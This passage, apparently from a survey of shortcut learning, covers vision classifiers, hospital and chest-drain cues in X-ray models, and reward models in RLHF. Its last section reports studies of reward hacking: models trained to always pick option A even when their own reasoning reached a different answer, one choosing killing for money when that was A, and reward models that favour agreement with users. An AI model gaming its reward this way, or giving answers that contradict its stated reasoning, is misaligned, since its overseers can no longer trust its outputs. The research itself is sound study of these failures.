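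Kim and colleagues therefore test each cue in separate images and record how high the correct label ranks among a network's guesses. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. But they chose categories with clear, comparably informative cues, which partly explains a result near 0.5. The test also measures whether a network can recognise each cue on its own, while the conflict images measure which cue it follows when they disagree.

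### When every cue predicts the label equally well

None of these tests can show why a classifier prefers one cue over another, because nobody knows how well texture and shape each predict the labels in ImageNet. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) removed this uncertainty by making several cues predict the labels equally well.

Suppose class 1 always contains small red squares, class 2 medium green triangles and class 3 large blue ellipses. A network can classify every training image by size, colour or shape alone. The researchers then test it on an unseen combination, such as a small blue triangle. If it predicts class 1, it is using size; if class 2, shape; and if class 3, colour. The image of a cat with an elephant's skin also puts cues in conflict, but the cues here are cleanly separate.

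Scimeca and colleagues scored each network once for each cue, treating that cue as the correct answer. A network that used only colour would score 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue, because two cues agree by chance in a third of all combinations.

Colour scored close to 100% in all three architectures tested: a fully connected network, a small ResNet and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out, size took its place. The ranking hardly changed across ten random starting points, so it was not due to chance. With the stars and moons, by contrast, the architecture determined whether a network could use position at all.

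On photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. None of these cues was as dominant as colour had been. The three together could not explain the networks' perfect accuracy on images like those in training, so the networks must also have used something the researchers had not labelled.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by the complexity of each cue, meaning the length of its shortest description. Many more parameter settings produce a rule based on a simple cue than one based on a complex cue, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. Their estimates of complexity correlated well with the networks' preferences.

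### Predictivity and availability

In practice, cues are rarely equally reliable, and a network may use the less reliable one. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two reasons for using a cue, its *predictivity* (how often it gives the right label) and its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

They built artificial data in which they could set a feature's predictivity and availability independently. Each example starts with two hidden numbers, *z*(s) for the potential shortcut and *z*(c) for the core feature, which is more predictive but less available. Both numbers tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other, and a feature's predictivity is the probability that the sign of its number matches the class. The researchers then multiply each number by an amplification factor and spread it across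 an input of 100 numbers. A larger factor makes a feature more available without making it more predictive.

A good classifier should make some use of both features, so using the shortcut is not a fault in itself. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare the trained network with the best possible classifier. They test both on *n* evenly spaced pairs of hidden values and calculate

reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z(s))| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z(c))| )

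shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

Here ŷ is 1 if the classifier chooses the positive class and 0 otherwise. Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature.

The table gives invented results for 100 test points, 25 for each combination of signs.

| Sign of z(s) | Sign of z(c) | Network answers "positive" | Best classifier answers "positive" |
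|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 25 | 25 |
| + | − | 20 | 10 |
| − | + | 5 | 15 |
| − | − | 0 | 0 |

For the network, the first sum is 25 + 20 − 5 = 40 and the second is 25 − 20 + 5 = 10, so its reliance is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6. For the best classifier, the sums are 20 and 30, so its reliance is −0.2. The shortcut bias is 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8. The network's reliance alone would have understated this bias, because the best classifier relies more on the core feature.

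When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the trained networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, they were biased towards a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the core feature. Linear networks showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and adding layers increased it.

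In images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two hidden numbers, a ResNet-18 also relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive than the smaller shape's. This supports Burgert and colleagues' objection to textures that fill the whole image. Hermann and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues in which networks relied more on shape as the background texture became fainter.

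In an experiment on Waterbirds, researchers kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. Accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier given the exact bird and background. Accuracy rose when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or removed its colour. A real network has to find the bird and background in the pixels, and availability describes how difficult that is. The comparison with the best classifier cannot identify the source of this difficulty, but the changes to the images point to the background's size and colour.

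Hermann and colleagues also have a theoretical result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If *a* is a feature's amplification and *μ* is the distance of its average value from zero in each class, a network with ReLU units is more sensitive to the feature with the larger

a · μ

Predictivity increases with *μ*, which is 1.28 for a predictivity of 0.9 and 0.52 for 0.7. By this rule, a cue that is right 70% of the time outweighs one that is right 90% of the time if it is amplified more than about 2.4 times as much. In a linear network, the sensitivities are always equal. The proof approximates the ReLU network and assumes that examples vary very little within each class, so the rule is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

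### Why available cues are learned faster

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* connects availability to how fast a network learns. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures, for each pair of examples, how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. If a step on a photograph of a gull over the sea also changes the output for a photograph of a sparrow over the sea, the kernel's value for that pair is nonzero.

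An eigenfunction of this kernel is a pattern of outputs across all the examples that training can correct as a unit. If the network's errors follow such a pattern, a training step shrinks all of them by the same proportion. The pattern's eigenvalue, λ, sets how fast they shrink. Any set of errors is a sum of these patterns, and for a very wide network trained with squared error, the part that follows pattern *i* after time *t* is

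error(t) = error(0) · e^(−η · λᵢ · t)

where η is the learning rate. Suppose one pattern separates images by background and has an eigenvalue of 10, while another separates them by bird and has an eigenvalue of 1. By the time the error in the first pattern has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error in the second is still at 63%.

The paper derives the eigenvalues for linear networks trained on clustered data. If the clusters' centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster that contains a share π of the examples has an eigenvalue of π + *v*, where *v* is the average variance within clusters. After training, the corresponding feature has a weight of size π / (π + *v*).

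| Share of examples | Variance | Eigenvalue | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.001 | 0.951 | 0.999 |
| 5% | 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.98 |

The network learns the larger cluster's feature first whether the clusters are tight or spread out, but the final weights differ much only when they are spread out. A network can therefore learn a shortcut first without relying mainly on it after training. This also qualifies Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks are unbiased, because their theory assumes almost no variance within classes. Their study also varies how strongly a feature appears in each input, while the cluster study varies how many examples share it.

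To apply the idea to real images, the researchers define the availability of a labelling as how closely it matches the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. The availability of a patch placed in the corner of digit images rose with its size, much like that of the larger shape in Hermann and colleagues' images. In a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels on both Waterbirds and the celebrity faces. This result fits the theory, but the researchers did not predict it in advance, because they found the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions and so already knew that the network followed them.

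Waterbirds has two shortcuts. One is the background, and the other is the class imbalance, which at first led the network to label every image a landbird. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* acknowledges that when a dataset has several shortcuts, the availability measure can miss one if a stronger one dominates the labels.

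## Chest X-rays: recognising the hospital instead of the disease

A shortcut can be harder to see than a patch or a background. Images collected in different places differ in many small ways, and a network can combine these differences to identify where an image came from. In medicine, the source of an image often predicts the diagnosis.

### Name that dataset

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple linear classifier to identify which of 12 image collections a photograph came from, using 1,000 photographs from each. It was right for 39% of new photographs, compared with 8% for guessing. The task was partly easy because some collections had more street scenes and others had more single objects. But a classifier given only cropped pictures of cars from five collections was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection had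 mostly side views, and another had many racing cars.

These differences also affected ordinary tasks, such as finding images that contain cars. The classifiers' average precision, which measures how well they rank those images above the rest, was 53.4% on the collection they were trained on and 27.5% on the others.

Later collections are much larger and more varied, but networks can still tell them apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network on a million images from each of three internet collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp). It correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, and a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Guessing would score 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

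As a control, Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from a single collection. Networks could memorise a small enough training set, but did no better than chance on new images. The real collections must therefore differ in ways that carry over to new images. Compression traces explain little of this, since a network trained and tested on heavily blurred images still scored 78.1%. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) links some of the differences to how people collected the images. YFCC comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr and has many outdoor scenes and people, while the other two come from web pages and contain more advertisements and graphics.

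### What the hospital alone predicts

The source was the correct answer in those experiments, but it becomes a spurious cue when the task is to diagnose a disease that is more common in one source than another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

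Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images were of outpatients. The labels also differed, because the software that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted an image as positive if the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Knowing the hospital therefore helped predict both how ill a patient was and how readily the software applied the label.

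Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The published counts are enough to work out the AUC of a rule that ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient. Mount Sinai had 14,515 of the 15,868 images with pneumonia (91.5%), but only 27,881 of the 138,648 without it (20.1%). Pairing one image of each kind at random gives four cases:

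| Image with pneumonia | Image without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Hospital-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | tie |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | wrong |

The AUC is 0.731 plus half of 0.252, or 0.857. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their test images and got 0.861. The next table compares the rule with their networks.

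| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| None (hospital-only rule) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.5 |

The network trained on both hospitals looked excellent on the mixed test set, with an AUC of 0.931. Within each hospital, it did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone. Nearly all of its advantage came from ranking pairs of images from different hospitals. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have ranked a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia above an NIH image without it in at least 97% of such pairs.

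The mixed test set clearly exaggerated how well the network could diagnose pneumonia, but the results do not show that combining the hospitals made the network worse elsewhere. It scored the highest of the three networks in Indiana, although Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence interval was wide (0.745 to 0.885).

In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues isolated the effect of prevalence. They drew 10,000 patients from each hospital, kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, and varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The hospital-only column below uses the same calculation as before.

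| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital-only AUC | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on new images from the same two hospitals and worse on images from Indiana. The decline in Indiana suggests real harm, but the confidence intervals for the best and worst results there overlap.

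### How a network recognises a hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital a chest X-ray came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, since hospitals use different tokens. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the hospital, because when the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

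Training and testing at one hospital does not avoid the problem either. Another network distinguished portable scans taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

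### COVID-19: positives from one source, negatives from another

In the Mount Sinai and NIH data, the hospital was an imperfect cue, and about 19% of the images conflicted with it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained networks on data with no such conflicts, because every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, mostly figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from NIH.

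The networks did well on new images from the same sources as their training data but lost half of their performance on images from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images instead also did much worse on the other dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the image edges and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues edited images to test whether these regions affected the network's predictions. Swapping the markers between one positive and one negative image multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

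The networks may also have learned some of the intended evidence. DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate image-generating network to make negative X-rays look positive. It changed the markers but also added cloudiness to the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, so the disease was visible enough for a network to learn. Still, the researchers concluded that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from signs of disease.

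They also warn that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that uses sex as a cue will keep some of the accuracy it gains from doing so. Patient positioning was a shortcut that worked in both of their datasets in this way.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each measure one image property, to test whether it separates positive from negative images. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the two groups in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain a shortcut that was not tested for, such as a marker.

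### When the treatment gives away the diagnosis

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who already have a drain, and the drain can be easier to see than the collapsed lung.

This shortcut fails where a diagnosis is most useful. Zech and colleagues point out that a patient arriving at an emergency department has no drain yet, so a network that relies on drains may miss the condition. Testing at other hospitals would not necessarily expose the problem, because they use drains too. In an earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without.

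Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, looked for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical reports. They used a separate classifier, or probe, to predict the disease at each of 17 points in the model's image network. On NIH images, the final probe had an AUC for pneumothorax of 0.839 overall, 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without.

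The small gap is hard to interpret. A drain-only rule would give every image in a group the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5 in both groups. The drain was also a weak cue in this test set. According to the labels, drains appeared in 63.5% of images with pneumothorax and 45.8% of those without, which gives a drain-only rule an AUC of 0.59 overall. Software produced the drain labels for the images without pneumothorax, and when Pedersen and colleagues checked five images by eye, they found drains in three labelled "no drain".

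Pedersen and colleagues also measured each probe's confidence, defined as how far its predicted probability was from 0.5. Confidence stayed low until the 13th block of layers, then rose most for images with pneumothorax, whether or not they showed a drain. Among images without pneumothorax, it was higher when there was a drain. They see the late rise as a sign of a shortcut, because earlier work found that networks pick up small, local cues in later layers. But the collapsed lung might also become recognisable only in later layers. Confidence also does not indicate which class a probe favoured, so the probes may have been more certain that patients with a drain but no pneumothorax did not have pneumothorax.

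The results for scanners are weaker still. For pneumothorax in PadChest, a Spanish collection, confidence rose in early layers, which would fit a cue spread across the image, such as scanner noise, but one of the two scanners had only four positive test images. Removing the drains from some images and repeating the predictions would test the drain shortcut more directly.

### Comparing heat maps across networks

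A single attribution map is difficult to read when the cue is spread across the image, as a patient's sex is in a chest X-ray. OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, instead compares the maps of three networks. Two learn to predict the diagnosis, one from biased data and one from balanced data, and the third learns to predict sex. OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their importance to each network. It then measures how closely the biased network's ranking matches the sex network's, after accounting for the balanced network's ranking.

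The researchers tried this on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as the diagnosis. In the biased training set, all but 50 of 10,000 images showed either a woman with an effusion or a man without one. The remaining correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the architecture and how they divided the images. It fell towards zero as they added conflicting examples.

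Decoding the patient's sex barely distinguished the biased networks from the balanced ones. In a ResNet-50, the AUC was 0.924 for the biased network and 0.909 for the balanced one, although the biased network had much lower worst-group accuracy. OSCAR distinguishes them better, but it requires sex labels and a balanced training set. Two networks can also rely on the same region for different reasons, and the attribution method may have its own biases.

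### Adding a disease to a real X-ray

Other diseases can also act as cues. Very ill patients often have several conditions at once, so a network might raise its estimate for all of them when it recognises one. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RoentMod* with an image generator that adds a chosen finding to a real X-ray. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six findings used in the main tests, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of images.

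Cooke and colleagues started with X-rays that had no reported findings, added a finding, and measured how four existing models' predictions for other findings changed. The predictions rose in all four models. In Ark+, the least affected, adding a lung mass raised predictions for other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. In ElixrB, predictions of pneumonia and of fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentiles when the researchers added a different finding.

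Some of these changes may have been correct, because the generator often added an enlarged heart that nobody had requested. It did so in 35% to 50% of images for most findings and in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs. The models may also have reacted to subtle traces of the editing. Passing an image through the generator without adding a finding would be a useful control.

Training on a mixture of real and edited images raised the AUC by 3% to 19% on NIH images, and by 1% to 11% for five of six findings on images from elsewhere. It also created a new bias. Each edited image had only one added finding, so the network learned to underestimate other findings when one was present.

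### Separating sex from the diagnosis

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared ways of removing a known cue. It also used pleural effusion and patient sex in CheXpert, but 95% of its training images showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one.

Their network turns each image into four numbers. It uses the first two, *z₁*, to predict effusion, and the other two, *z₂*, to predict sex. Feature disentanglement tries to keep information about sex out of *z₁* by adding a penalty to the loss:

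loss = ½ · (effusion loss + sex loss) + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

*D* measures how strongly the two pairs of numbers depend on each other, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One choice for *D* is distance correlation, which is zero only if the pairs are statistically independent. Another is an estimate of their mutual information, which requires training an extra network. Adversarial training instead teaches the network to produce features from which a second classifier cannot predict sex. The simplest alternative is rebalancing, which repeats examples of the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis until they are as common as the others.

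The table shows AUCs on a balanced test set, where sex is unrelated to effusion, and an inverted one, where the training correlation is reversed. The last column shows how often a classifier could recover the patient's sex from the numbers used to predict effusion (chance is 50%).

| Training | Balanced | Inverted | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
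| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

The ordinary network had learned some of the intended evidence for effusion, even though its AUC of 0.46 on the inverted set was close to chance. A rule based only on sex would score 0.05 on that set, because only 5% of patients there follow the pattern from training. The network's AUC of 0.79 on the balanced set confirms that it had learned more than this rule. It also had to predict sex as a second task, which may have made that cue easier to use than it would be in a network trained only to diagnose.

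Müller and Berens recommend combining distance correlation with rebalancing. For chest X-rays, this raised the inverted AUC by only 0.01 over rebalancing alone, well within the variation between training runs. The combination did remove more information about sex, but the network trained with rebalancing alone hardly seemed to use the information it retained. The evidence for the combination is stronger for their eye scans, where they added an artificial cue and the inverted AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.98. All of these methods need a label for the cue.

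### When the cue is useful clinical information

Doctors take into account where a patient is and who they are. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray multiplies the odds of pneumonia by five. With a prevalence of 34.2%, as in the Mount Sinai images, the probability of pneumonia rises to 72%. With 1.2%, as in the NIH images, it rises to only 6%. Ignoring this difference would make the probabilities wrong, provided the prevalence figures reflect the patients and not just the labelling.

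Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from does not help a doctor there tell which patients have pneumonia. If the network's task is to read the X-ray, relying on the hospital is a shortcut. It would be safer to train the network to read the lungs, then adjust its probabilities for local prevalence in a separate, visible step that staff can update when prevalence changes.

The same reasoning applies to sex, age and the use of a portable scanner, which may predict disease in many hospitals. Zech and colleagues note that a network relying on such cues could work well elsewhere and still be of limited clinical use. The doctor usually knows these facts already. If a network raises its estimate because a patient was too ill to leave the ward, and the doctor then raises it further for the same reason, the final estimate counts that evidence twice.

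Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on when it appears. Age and sex are known before the diagnosis, but doctors usually insert a chest drain only after making the diagnosis. A drain could be legitimate evidence for software that sorts old records, but it is a shortcut for software that diagnoses new patients, however well it predicts the label.

### How early does a network learn the cue?

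None of the studies of hospitals, drains or sex described here tracked how networks used the cue from the first training steps. Zech and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues tested finished networks. They used validation images from the same sources as the training images to choose when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, which could favour a network that relied on the source. Pedersen and colleagues measured the layer at which a prediction emerges in a frozen network, which does not show when the network learned it during training.

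Murali and colleagues come closest, since they saw clusters of easily classified images after one epoch of training on collapsed lungs. But one epoch on the NIH training set that Pedersen and colleagues used takes about 2,200 steps (69,625 images in batches of 32).

Indirect evidence suggests that a network could adopt such cues very quickly. DeGrave and colleagues also took a network trained only on ImageNet photographs, froze its features and fitted a single new layer to detect COVID-19. Its performance dropped at least as much on images from other hospitals as that of a fully trained network. If source cues caused that drop, the network already had the features needed to recognise them before it was trained on any X-rays, and only the new layer had to learn to use them. A direct test would track the network's predictions for healthy patients with drains, and for untreated patients without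 them, over the first few hundred training steps.

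## Answer position and length in language models trained on rewards

A language model writes text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels, but its training often depends on a classifier. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward model relies on a shortcut, the language model can learn to exploit it, which is one form of *reward hacking*.

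Most reward models give each answer a score, *r*. As Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, explain, the difference between two scores then becomes a probability:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If a reward model scores two answers 2.0 and 0.5, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 82%. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss on people's choices, as for an ordinary two-class classifier. The intended evidence is the quality of the answers, but length, formatting, tone and agreement with the user can all serve as spurious cues.

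The direction of a cue can differ between datasets. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examines three sets of paired answers about images. The preferred answer was the longer one in 67.8% of pairs in one set and 59.8% in another, but only 31.5% in the third, where a model could do well by favouring short answers. Even the strongest of these cues has far more exceptions than the backgrounds in Waterbirds. The text also contained cues other than length. Reward models that never saw the images still did surprisingly well, as did classifiers that saw only one sentence of each SNLI pair.

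### A correct reward that teaches the wrong rule

When a problem has a known answer, a program can check the model's answer and assign the reward. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) showed in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* that a model can learn a shortcut even when this check never makes a mistake.

The training data consisted of 1,266 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, rewritten as multiple-choice questions with four options. The correct option was always A in the biased version, while the control version had its options shuffled. As with the stars and moons, the biased training data contained no conflicting examples, so a model earned the same reward whether it solved the problem or just chose A. The models were then tested on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

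The ten models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had roughly 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The researchers used three random seeds and trained the models with GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to each question and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Answers received reward for following the required format and naming the correct option, but not for the quality of their reasoning.

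Many of the smaller models ended up choosing A more than 90% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A for about 99% of the test questions after biased training, with 26% accuracy, and for 33% after unbiased training, with 67% accuracy. For Llama 3.1-8B, the share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%, while accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. If A is correct for a quarter of the questions, 31% is about the highest score possible with that many A answers, so Llama must have been right nearly every time it chose another letter.

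Other models were much less affected. The larger Qwen2.5 models received the same reward but kept high accuracy and rarely defaulted to answer A.

### How early did the position shortcut appear?

During training, Mishra and colleagues tested checkpoints on validation questions with shuffled options. Shuffling separates the shortcut from the intended evidence, which Du and colleagues could not do with their ten checks during training on MNLI. On a graph, Mishra and colleagues marked the first checkpoint at which each model's share of A answers, averaged over seeds, reached 75%. They give no step numbers for these points in the text. They say only that the shift in susceptible models happened "rapidly" and that its timing and strength varied between models and seeds.

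The base models did not have such a strong preference for A, so the experiment is good evidence that the shortcut formed during training. It does not show that this happened in the first few iterations.

The order of the training stages may also have made the shortcut appear sooner. The models first gave only a letter, then a letter followed by their reasoning, and in the last stage their reasoning followed by a letter. In most stages, a model therefore had to choose an option before it could write out any working, which made the answer's position much easier to use than the solution. A model allowed to reason before answering from the start of training might have taken longer to settle on A.

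### Right reasoning, wrong letter

Some models still solved the problems after learning to choose option A. On a question about the difference in price between two juice boxes, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated $11 − $9 = $2, which was option D, but then answered A, which was $3.

Mishra and colleagues used two checks to measure how often a model reasoned correctly but chose the wrong option. One compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer. In the other, a language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table shows these cases as a share of all test questions. "Retrained" is the biased model after another 200 training steps with shuffled options.

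| Model | Number check, biased | Judge, unbiased | Judge, biased | Judge, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.9% | 21.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

The two checks give very different results for Qwen2.5-3B, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The judge also flagged many cases in the smallest model after unbiased training, when there was no position shortcut to explain them. But the results of both checks rose sharply in the middle-sized Qwen models. These models still had the intended evidence and even wrote it down, but it no longer determined their answers.

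The preference for A carried over to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average share of A answers rose from 27% to 77%. The researchers also asked the biased model to choose between earning money by killing people and through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A and never when the options were swapped, so it was following the letter rather than the content.

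Retraining with shuffled options only partly removed the habit of choosing A. In two of three runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A for about 84% of the questions on other subjects, and it chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A. A model tested only on mathematics could therefore look more corrected than it is. These extra tests are small, though, and a cue that is always right in training is an extreme case.

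### What reward models prefer

Learned reward models have subtler preferences. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top model on the public ranking RewardBench 2. To measure length bias, they compared an incorrect answer to each mathematics problem with two correct ones, a concise version averaging 171 words and a padded version averaging 477. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the concise and padded versions to the incorrect answer equally often.

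All five models had a significant length bias, but its direction varied. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance with answers of ordinary length but usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models penalised padding, sometimes so much that they preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that ordinary reward models penalised longer answers to mathematics problems.

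Fein and colleagues found several other biases:

- **Hedging:** Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.
- **Position:** Accuracy depended on where the correct answer appeared in a list of options, with differences of 2% to 28%.
- **Agreement:** When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, although they had ranked the correct answer highest without the suggestion.
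- **Writing style:** Rewards correlated with how closely an answer resembled a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

The researchers then tried to remove these biases without retraining. For length, they averaged the reward model's final internal features over padded answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as a direction *p* of length 1. They then removed that direction from the features *h* of every new answer:

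h(new) = h − (p · h) · p

This reduced the correlation between length and reward in the DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same approach reduced the penalty for hedging, and position bias in three of the models. It did not work for agreement with suggestions, because favouring wrong suggestions less also meant favouring correct ones less, or had other drawbacks.

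### A correction that follows the shortcut during training

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) corrected reward models during training. They altered the formatting, wordiness or tone of the preferred answer while keeping its content, and measured how much this changed the gap between its score and the rejected answer's. They then gave less weight in the loss to pairs with large changes.

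The correction raised the accuracy of a reward model with 4 billion parameters from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard part of a test called RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Guessing would score 50%, so style had misled the model after ordinary training, and the corrected model still did no better than chance on these pairs.

The researchers also infer, from indirect evidence, that reliance on style emerges during training, so early measurements pick out the wrong examples. When they measured sensitivity to style only once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs was 38.5%, worse than with no correction. Measuring it once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%. Repeated measurements helped, and more frequent ones helped more.

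This result seems to conflict with the claim that shortcuts are settled in the first iterations, because a single measurement after the warm-up should then have worked fairly well. Another possible explanation is that differences in reward grow during training. Because the method measures sensitivity in units of reward, early measurements would then make the correction too weak, even if they identified the right examples.

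### When length is evidence of quality

A long answer may be better because it contains something that a short one leaves out, such as a step in a proof or a side effect of a drug, so preferring it can be partly correct. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work that separates how desirable an answer is from how much information it contains. They accept that length may have some effect, but hold that padding alone should not make a reward model score a wrong answer above a right one.

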